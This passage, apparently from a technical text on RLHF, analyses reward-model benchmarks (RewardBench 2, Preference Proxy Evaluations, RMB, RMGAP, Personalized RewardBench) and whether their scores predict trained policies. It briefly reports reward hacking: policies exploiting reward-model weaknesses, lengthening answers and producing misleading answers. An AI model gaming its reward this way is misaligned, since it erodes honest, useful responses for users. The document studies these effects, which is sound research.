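Much of what people want from a chatbot has no correct answer. In *Lecture 8*, on preferences and preference data, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. A benchmark like RewardBench 2 can't include that question without treating somebody's taste as the correct answer. It also can't test whether a reward model scores a patient explanation higher than a curt one when both are right. Its Ties subset does compare correct answers with each other, but models do better on it when they score those answers alike.

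Malik and colleagues avoided some disputed cases in Safety by excluding subjective questions, ambiguous requests and requests that treat the chatbot as a person. The remaining items still involve judgements about policy. For example, one user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark counts the refusal as correct because of the risk of infection and scarring. Some people would reasonably prefer a guide with clear advice on hygiene.

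Every Safety item has one response that refuses and three that comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would score well. The first RewardBench guarded against this by including 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, where the correct response is to help.

Using models as judges is another limitation. If GPT-4o and Claude made the same factual error, the Factuality labels could contain it, and a reward model that scored the item correctly would lose points. Discarding the items on which the two judges disagreed made the labels more reliable, but probably also removed many of the hardest questions.

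*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, from LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, objects more broadly that judge-made labels and deliberately altered responses both introduce bias, and that such pairs don't resemble the responses a reward model scores during RLHF. Malik and colleagues' own tests partly support this. Reward models scored lower on Factuality when all the wrong responses contained natural errors than when some contained errors the team had requested. The final version of their benchmark mixes the two kinds, partly because using only natural errors would have left too few items. Its Factuality scores may therefore overstate how well a reward model would catch the mistakes a policy makes by accident.

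## Benchmarks based on human votes and differing users

To test how well a reward model predicts human preferences, developers have to compare its rankings with people's choices. Those choices include disagreements and mistakes, so even an ideal reward model would score below 100%.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* takes its human labels from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 50,000 votes so that 20 popular language models appeared equally often. After removing duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, they kept 16,038 votes by 6,120 people. Just over half of the prompts are in English. The team favoured language models that had already been through RLHF, expecting their answers to be harder for a reward model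 to tell apart.

These voters wrote the prompts themselves, so they know what they wanted, while a hired annotator often has to guess. The voters can still miss errors, which may be why a reward model trained on such votes encouraged misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of votes, excluding ties, on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. The other measures compare whole language models. Each vote is between two known models, so researchers can turn the reward model's choices into win rates for all 190 pairs of the 20 models and compare these with the win rates from people's votes. Row-wise correlation measures, for each language model, how closely its 19 win rates under the reward model follow those under people's votes. Rank correlation compares the reward model's overall ranking of the models with the ranking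 from people's votes. Separability is the share of the 190 pairs in which the confidence intervals around the two models' scores under the reward model don't overlap.

The table gives some of the results that LMArena published for the hard prompts.

| Reward model or judge | Accuracy | Row-wise correlation | Rank correlation | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 81% |
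| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 79% |
| Length alone | 59.8% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 76% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.67 | 0.86 | 79% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 69% |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the fewest votes but ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as people did. This can happen when a reward model's errors are mostly random. Suppose people prefer language model A to B in 70% of votes, and the reward model picks A 60% of the time, regardless of which answer the voter chose. It matches only 54% of the votes (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), but over many votes it still puts A ahead. Scoring answers by length matches more votes than Skywork does, but it consistently overrates wordy models, and that error doesn't cancel out over many votes.

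LMArena therefore suggests using accuracy for tasks that rank individual responses, such as training, and rank correlation for tasks that rank language models. Separability can mislead on its own, because a reward model can separate two language models with high confidence but rank them in the wrong order. The length baseline separated 76% of the pairs but scored 36% on a measure of whether confident rankings match people's, compared with 94% for Athene-RM-70B.

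The benchmark's other half checks correctness automatically. In that half, the longer answer was right only 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time on programming problems. A reward model could therefore improve its score on the votes by favouring length while getting worse at recognising correct answers. Frick and colleagues also used nine of the reward models to train language models, to find out which measures predict the results of that training.

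### RMB

Chatbot Arena uses whatever prompts its visitors write. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead chose 49 scenarios first, then found prompts for each, mostly from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Of these, 37 concern helpfulness, such as translating a technical document or comforting someone, and 12 concern harmlessness, such as requests about weapons or self-harm. The researchers dropped the prompts that a weak language model handled well and collected responses to the rest from 14 language models.

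RMB's labels came from GPT-4 rather than people. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good response should have, then scored every response on a five-point scale. Responses with different scores were paired, except those more than 2.5 points apart, which would have been too easy. This left about 17,000 pairs. To check the labels, three people judged 200 pairs without the option of a tie. They agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model with a perfect score on RMB would therefore always match GPT-4 but match people only about three-quarters of the time.

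RMB also has a best-of-N test. Each of its roughly 3,800 items contains one winning response and two to five losing ones, and the reward model must score the winner above all the losers. The table shows a few results.

| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-N | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
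| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 54.3% |

GPT-4o had the best overall average, which may partly reflect its similarity to the GPT-4 model that wrote the labels. That can't explain every result, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on helpfulness. Performance on harmlessness varied a lot between scenarios. In scenarios involving sex, some models were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance. All the models were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

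Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of −0.57 between the top ten models' rankings on helpfulness and harmlessness, and conclude that there is a trade-off. But comparing only models with high overall scores can create a negative correlation, because a model that is weak on one goal reaches the top ten only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models in the main results, the rank correlation between average helpfulness and average harmlessness scores is about +0.67, so models that were better at judging one were generally better at judging the other.

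### The ceiling that disagreement sets

The formula for how often one person repeats an answer also works for two people. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability q, and q is the same for every pair, then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

Writing a for the agreement rate and solving for q gives

q = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2.

The annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each vote independently had the same chance of going to the better response, that chance was about 84%, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A reward model that always picked the better response would then match 84% of single votes, and no model could do better without information about the individual voter. Zhou and colleagues put the usual limit on agreement at 70–80%, which implies ceilings of 82–89%.

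The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is higher than the rate at which annotators agree, because an ideal reward model disagrees with an annotator only when the annotator makes a mistake, while two annotators can disagree because of a mistake by either one. So a reward model with 75% accuracy predicts a person's vote better than another annotator would, but could still improve.

The same reasoning can correct a measured accuracy for errors in the votes. Suppose a reward model picks the better response with probability p, annotators do so with probability q, and their errors are independent. The model then matches a vote with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If q is 0.84, a measured accuracy of 67% corresponds to a p of 0.75.

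The weakest assumption is that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose a share m of people prefer the more popular response in a pair, and let d = 2m − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. Over many pairs, the agreement rate is (1 + the average of d²)/2, and the ceiling is (1 + the average of d)/2. Since d lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of the average of d². So the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the value from the formula for q. With 73% agreement, the ceiling could be anywhere from 73% to 84%.

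| Mix of pairs | Agreement | Best possible accuracy on single votes |
|---|---|---|
| 84% favour the same response in every pair | 73% | 84% |
| 95% favour the same response in half the pairs, 67% in the rest | 73% | 81% |
| Everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest | 73% | 73% |

Using the majority of several votes as the label raises the ceiling if the disagreement comes from occasional mistakes. If q is 0.84 for every pair, the majority of three people is right 93% of the time and the majority of five is right 97% of the time. Extra votes don't help when people are evenly split, because the majority then depends on who happened to answer. The ceiling in the last row of the table would stay at 73% no matter how many people voted.

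Dropping ties also inflates accuracy. Suppose 30% of pairs are toss-ups, and a reward model is right on 80% of the rest. If people must always choose, its accuracy is 71%. If they can call the toss-ups ties and the benchmark drops them, the same model's accuracy is 80%. Accuracy without ties also doesn't show whether the model gives similar scores to equally good responses.

Chatbot Arena normally has only one vote on each pair of answers, so its votes alone can't show how often two visitors would agree. The best result in LMArena's table, 68.6% for a group of language-model judges, is probably some way below the highest score a judge could achieve on these votes, but the data can't show how far.

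### Recent accuracies on real votes

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much reward models can differ on such votes. It compared two reward models on pairs where a person had chosen a winner. One is LMArena's unreleased model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on over five million human preferences. The other is the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The margins of error in the table assume that the votes are independent.

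| Prompts | Votes | LMArena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% (±6) | 57.3% (±7) |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% (±6) | 70.8% (±8) |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 71.5% (±6) | 65.5% (±7) |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% (±4) | 59.6% (±5) |

The samples are small, so the 6-point gap on other expert subjects could be due to chance, but the other gaps of 15 to 17 points are too large to dismiss. The gaps don't show whether size or training data matters more, because LMArena's model has an advantage in both. It probably also benefits from training on votes like those in the test. The public model does much better on RewardBench 2, so a good score there doesn't guarantee agreement with voters.

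The 87.5% on mathematics is above the 84% ceiling calculated earlier, but that ceiling was for data with 73% agreement. People probably agree more often about mathematics answers, especially once ties are removed.

Li and colleagues wanted to use reward models in place of votes to rank 18 language models. On coding prompts, the ranking from LMArena's reward model had a correlation of 0.85 with the public Chatbot Arena ranking, compared with 0.51 for the ranking from the public Skywork model. On other expert subjects, the figures were 0.87 and 0.25. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out over hundreds of prompts, so the Skywork model probably favoured some language models consistently.

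### When the best answer depends on the request

A vote shows what one person liked, but a benchmark usually treats it as evidence of what any user would like. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) drops the assumption that there is one best answer. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same task, written by language models in four styles that differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. A language model then reads all four and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice.

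One item has two prompts about the meaning of "armed robbery": a request for a precise legal definition and a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. It also has two responses, one short and formal, the other long and casual. A good reward model should rank the formal response first for the legal definition and the casual one first for the workshop.

This design prevents a general preference for one style from raising the score. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always favoured the longest response would be right for one prompt in four, the same as guessing. The best of the 24 models and scoring methods tested put the right response first 49.27% of the time. In comparisons of two responses, where guessing gives 50%, the best result was 69.97%. Reward models therefore take the prompt into account, but not reliably.

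Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt and counted how often a reward model ranked all four responses in the same order each time.

| Model | Right response first | Right in pairs | Same order for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, writing out a full ranking | 49.3% | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 31.1% | 55.4% | 58.8% |

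The first two models were about equally accurate, but Qwen3-235B's ranking changed far more often with the wording. The consistency measure is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure. It is also meaningful only alongside accuracy, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. This may partly explain the Llama model's high consistency score.

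RMGAP is almost entirely synthetic. Language models wrote the responses and the prompts, two other models reviewed them, and a third settled disagreements. People inspected a random 20% of the items. Programs checked that the mathematics and code were correct, so style should be the main difference between those responses. Some of the reward models' apparent errors may still be reasonable, since a person given the same prompt might not choose the response the prompt was written to match. Testing people on the same items would show how often that happens. The prompts state or strongly imply the preference, so RMGAP tests whether a reward model can follow a request about style, not whether it can work out what a particular person likes.

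### When the best answer depends on the person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that second test. It uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, an existing dataset. Each question comes from a different user and has a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. For one question about a problem at work, the points included communicating with a supervisor. The chosen answer encouraged a structured conversation, while the rejected one kept to technical matters.

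Annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote the ones they found unsatisfactory. The chosen answers averaged about 4.9 on the user's own points, and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected answers were also less helpful in general, averaging 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. The ratings therefore don't quite support the claim by Ma and colleagues that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user.

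Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94%. By default, the reward models had no information about the user, so the main results show how well a reward model can predict what someone wants from the question alone. It can often do so because many of the points on a user's list are things that most people would want. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the list, its accuracy rose to 98–99%, which is to be expected because it had written one answer to cover the list and the other to avoid it.

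Style may also reveal some of the chosen answers. A simple classifier using only the frequency of common words such as "the" and "but" picked the chosen answer 61–65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style alone isn't enough, but 65% is close to the accuracy of several reward models, although the classifier had the advantage of training on this benchmark. Rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about 2 percentage points, which is better evidence that they weren't relying on particular phrases.

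The researchers also tried giving the reward models ten relevant items from each user's history. This lowered accuracy, perhaps because the models had never trained on such input. Results improved when a separate model first turned the history into a list of points the user would probably care about, so personal information can help but may need to be processed first.

### Whether Personalized RewardBench predicts results

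Ma and colleagues then tested whether reward models that did better on the benchmark also led to responses that suited users better. They used six reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a small policy, and separately to train that policy with PPO. A larger language model judged the responses against each user's list of points. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judgements was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. Two older personalised benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

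The paper's description of the benchmark as a faithful predictor is much too strong. With only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The paper's confidence intervals show that it measured each model's accuracy fairly precisely, but six models are too few to establish a relationship. The least accurate model, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best results with both methods.

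The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, so overoptimisation may have affected them. The policy trained with the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model finished with an average score of 0.08, below the untrained policy's 0.14.

### Tests of social bias

A reward model may also treat some groups of people unfairly. An average score can't show whether it does, because biases for and against different groups can offset each other. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested five reward models with high scores on the first RewardBench and ran the same tests on a wider pool of 27 models.

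The paper measures bias with two datasets. StereoSet gives a short context followed by two possible sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. WinoGender has sentences about people in various occupations, with versions that differ only in the gender of the pronoun. The paper reports log-odds, which are zero when a model chooses each option equally often. The table converts these to percentages, so 50% means no overall preference.

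| Reward model | RewardBench | Favoured the sentence against the stereotype | Favoured "she" over "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 47% | 47% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 49% | 27% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 46% | 51% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 59% | 60% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 45% | 65% |

Skywork-8B favoured the sentence against the stereotype 60% of the time for religion and 57% for race, but only 42% for professions and 36% for gender. These opposite preferences cancel out, so its overall rate of 49% is almost neutral. The two datasets can also give different results for the same model. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between pronouns on WinoGender, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference of the five models for gender stereotypes, choosing them about two-thirds of the time.

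Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance, and RewardBench scores were also unrelated to the size of the gender preference on WinoGender. The scores correlated more strongly (0.80) with accuracy on questions about safety and morality, so recognising a harmful answer and avoiding stereotypes seem to be partly separate abilities. The results for race and religion mostly reflect differences between families of language models. Within a family, models with higher scores didn't stereotype less.

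Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to choose irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. The other four models chose the relevant sentence in 87–95% of pairs. However, when Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, InternLM2-7B also strongly preferred the relevant sentence, and its overall preference against stereotypes disappeared.

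A similar change on WinoGender altered 9–32% of the models' choices and raised the share of pairs in which Skywork-8B favoured "she" from 27% to 39%, so the exact percentages depend on the wording of the prompt. The tests also use single sentences, which are unlike most chatbot answers. The results give developers good reason to test for each kind of bias separately, but the study involved no policy training, so it can't show how much of a reward model's bias would appear in a chatbot trained on its scores.

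## Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

A benchmark helps developers choose a reward model only if higher-scoring reward models lead to better responses in use. To test this, researchers have to use several reward models to train a policy or pick its responses, then check whether the models with higher benchmark scores produce better responses. Ma and colleagues call the mismatch between benchmark scores and response quality the "proxy gap".

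This check is expensive. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that its result depends on the training algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of computation as well as the reward model. It adds that human approval often serves as both the training signal and the test, so people will probably miss the same errors in both.

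### Votes on nine trained policies

Frick and colleagues ran this check on Preference Proxy Evaluations, their benchmark of Chatbot Arena votes and automatically checked answers. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with nine reward models. For each reward model, they used the highest-scoring response to a prompt as the chosen response and one from a randomly drawn rank as the rejected response. They trained one policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

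The table combines these results with accuracies from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. The Arena scores have margins of error of about ±10 points.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes, hard prompts | Accuracy on checked answers | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
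| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, though these gaps are within the margin of error. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of votes between the two. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

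Accuracy on human votes best predicted the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models predicted almost nothing. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was one of the best at this, but the policy trained with it did no better than the starting model. Accuracy is likely the better predictor because it directly measures performance on individual pairs, which training uses. Using only the accuracy in each reward model's weakest category raised the correlation slightly, to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

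Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the trained policies' results. But the team had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones.

With only nine reward models, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and that correlation is for the best of many measures the researchers compared. For the hard-prompt accuracies in the table, the correlation is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers developed. The benchmark's votes and the final votes also came from the same website. The study is therefore modest evidence that a reward model that agrees with Arena voters helps train a policy they prefer. DPO on one fixed set of responses also gives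 a policy less chance to exploit a reward model than reinforcement learning does.

### Similar accuracy, different results

A different team, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used models in place of people. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each one served in turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

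share of improvement = (gold reward with the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward with the gold model − starting gold reward).

RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. More accurate reward models tended to work better, but those with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

If a reward model's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would be enough to predict the result. In that case,

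accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(s.d. of true reward / s.d. of noise),

where π is the number 3.14 and s.d. means standard deviation. When the two standard deviations are equal, so that half of any gain in score is real, accuracy is 75%. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain is real. Some of the team's results were far from this curve. In some combinations the gold reward also fell with further optimisation, which noise of this kind can't cause.

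The choice of test items affected how well accuracy predicted the results. For best-of-N on mathematics problems, accuracy on mathematics correlated with the results at 0.61, while accuracy on chat, code or safety correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO, matching the subject didn't reliably help, and the correlation for mathematics was 0.15.

Wen and colleagues expected test responses from the policy itself to predict better than responses from other models, but found no consistent advantage. The quality of the responses mattered more. Pairs of excellent and middling responses best predicted PPO results, while pairs of middling and poor responses better predicted best-of-N results. PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses, so it depends more on the reward model's ability to tell good responses apart.

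### RewardBench 2 and two kinds of use

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on a larger scale. They generated 16 responses per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model finetuned on demonstrations, and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. The prompts came from seven tests covering subjects such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its picks.

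The benchmark's Factuality domain was the best single predictor, and its Mathematics domain predicted performance on mathematics and code especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills. Six of the seven tests have checkable answers, so the result is stronger evidence about choosing correct responses than about choosing ones people like. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but choosing between two reward models near the top is harder.

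The team then trained the same starting policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but average policy scores stayed near 60 for reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark. The team reported the best saved version of each policy across several settings, which may have hidden some differences, such as how soon a policy began to get worse.

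Some reward models with high benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Performance dropped most when the reward model and the policy started from different models, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct for the reward model and Tulu 3 SFT for the policy. Those two share a pretrained base, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't remove it. Performance also fell when a reward model was trained only on Skywork's preference data and PPO used prompts from Tulu's.

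The experiment shows that a benchmark can be a good guide for best-of-N but a poor one for reinforcement learning, though it doesn't explain why origins matter so much. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own models instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Generative reward models in training

The same problem affects generative reward models. *R-Align* compares two that have almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks.

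| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Policy after training | Improved | Collapsed |

The researchers attribute the difference to the reasons the models gave. In an example from the paper, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but the reason it gives is that the reply has bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro checked each explanation against a reference. A measure that required both the verdict and the reasons to be right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for verdict accuracy alone.

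That contrast depends heavily on the RRM-32B collapse. Without that model, the correlations across the paper's other six reward models are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasons still looks useful, but six reward models are too few to show that it is clearly better. Two of the six were also trained to give the kind of reasons that score well on the stricter measure.

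*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a family of NVIDIA models, reports that RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but that a higher-scoring reward model didn't always produce a better policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy earned higher rewards mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy had the best results on Arena-Hard after a correction for style.

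More training can also make a reward model more accurate but worse for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved several versions of a reward model for stories as training raised its accuracy from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version did, although this comparison relied on another model's judgments of the policies' stories.

### A correct ranking with nearly equal scores

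Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses how far apart they are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy can learn extremely slowly from a reward model that ranks every response correctly.

Suppose A is the best answer to a prompt, B is second and C is worst, and the policy gives each of them a third of the time. Reward model 1 scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is the right order. Reward model 2 scores them 1, −1 and 0, so it wrongly puts C above B. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Without a KL penalty, training changes an answer's logit at the rate

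probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

For A, this is 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.0033 with model 1 and 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 with model 2. The policy therefore needs 100 times as many small steps to learn to give A with model 1, even though model 1 is perfectly accurate. The objective is almost flat with model 1, because changing the policy hardly changes its average score.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores among a policy's own responses to a prompt. It is about 0.00007 for model 1 and 0.67 for model 2. They prove that the time needed to increase the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

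With a KL penalty, small reward gaps also limit how much the policy can learn. When β is 0.1, the ideal policy under model 1 raises the odds of A over B by a factor of only e^0.1, or about 1.11.

Multiplying model 1's scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models in their experiments on a common scale before comparing them. But a reward model whose scores vary widely overall can still give nearly the same score to everything a particular policy writes. For example, it might separate sensible answers from nonsense but barely distinguish one sensible answer from another. A weak policy could then improve quickly when trained with it and a strong one slowly, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

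### Testing reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested this on a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, itself a reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models. They also made a version of the gold reward that kept its ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. The table shows five of the seven rewards they tested.

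| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the gold reward. As training continued, the learned reward models' errors mattered more, so the gains from them levelled off sooner than the gains from the gold reward.

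After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in gold reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, but that doesn't mean accuracy is harmful, because two of the seven rewards combined perfect accuracy with low variance, one of them by design.

A second experiment used four public reward models to train several policies, and the reward model that gave the best results depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised the scores it gave the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in gold reward. A developer therefore needs a reward model with both high accuracy and high variance.

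### What changes when the algorithm standardises scores

These experiments mainly used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average of the others. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores in the group, which removes differences in scale. The table shows this calculation for single groups of three responses.

| Scores of A, B and C | Standardised scores |
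|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.51, 0.50, −1 | 0.71, 0.70, −1.41 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first two rows become identical, so the slow training in the worked example disappears. But standardising doesn't help when one very bad response dominates the standard deviation, as in the third row, where A and B still score almost the same. It also doesn't help when all the scores are equal, so *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) selects training tasks on which the starting policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. In practice, the algorithm adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so extremely small gaps still produce weaker updates.

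Standardising can also amplify noise. If three answers are equally good and the gaps of 0.01 between their scores are noise, GRPO treats those gaps as full-sized differences in quality. With GRPO, the overall spread of scores should matter less, and accuracy on close pairs of the policy's own responses should matter more. Razin and colleagues also used GRPO in some of their policy comparisons, but their proof covers the objective without standardising.

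### Errors that do no harm

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a mistake's effect depends on how the policy responds to it during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by whether they slow, speed up or do not affect the rise in true reward.

The surprising case is an error that helps. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and a bad one has −1. The policy starts by giving them 1%, 19% and 80% of the time, so its average reward is −0.638. The formula for changes in the logits gives

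- **Best response:** 0.01 × (1 + 0.638) = 0.016
- **Mediocre response:** 0.19 × (0.8 + 0.638) = 0.273

The mediocre response's logit rises about 17 times as fast because the policy already gives it more often. Once the policy gives it almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best response is then only 0.2 above average and extremely rare, so progress nearly stops. If the reward model instead wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy's average score becomes −0.98, and only the best response is above it. Training then moves directly towards the best response and reaches it sooner than it would have with the correct score.

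Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their full classification follows.

| Error in the score | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful, because the policy can learn to give it |
| A bad response, more common than the best one, gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it |
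| A response gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Usually benign, unless it is the best response |
| A response the policy almost never gives gets the wrong score | Benign for a limited amount of training |
| A mediocre response, more common than the best one, gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

The fourth row is compatible with the earlier finding that optimisation magnifies rare errors, because the two differ in how long training lasts. The proof covers a fixed training time, and the longer that time is, the rarer the response has to be.

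The theory assumes a simplified policy, one prompt and exact gradients. If the mediocre and best responses are similar enough that learning one makes the other more likely, learning the mediocre response may help the policy reach the best one instead of preventing it.

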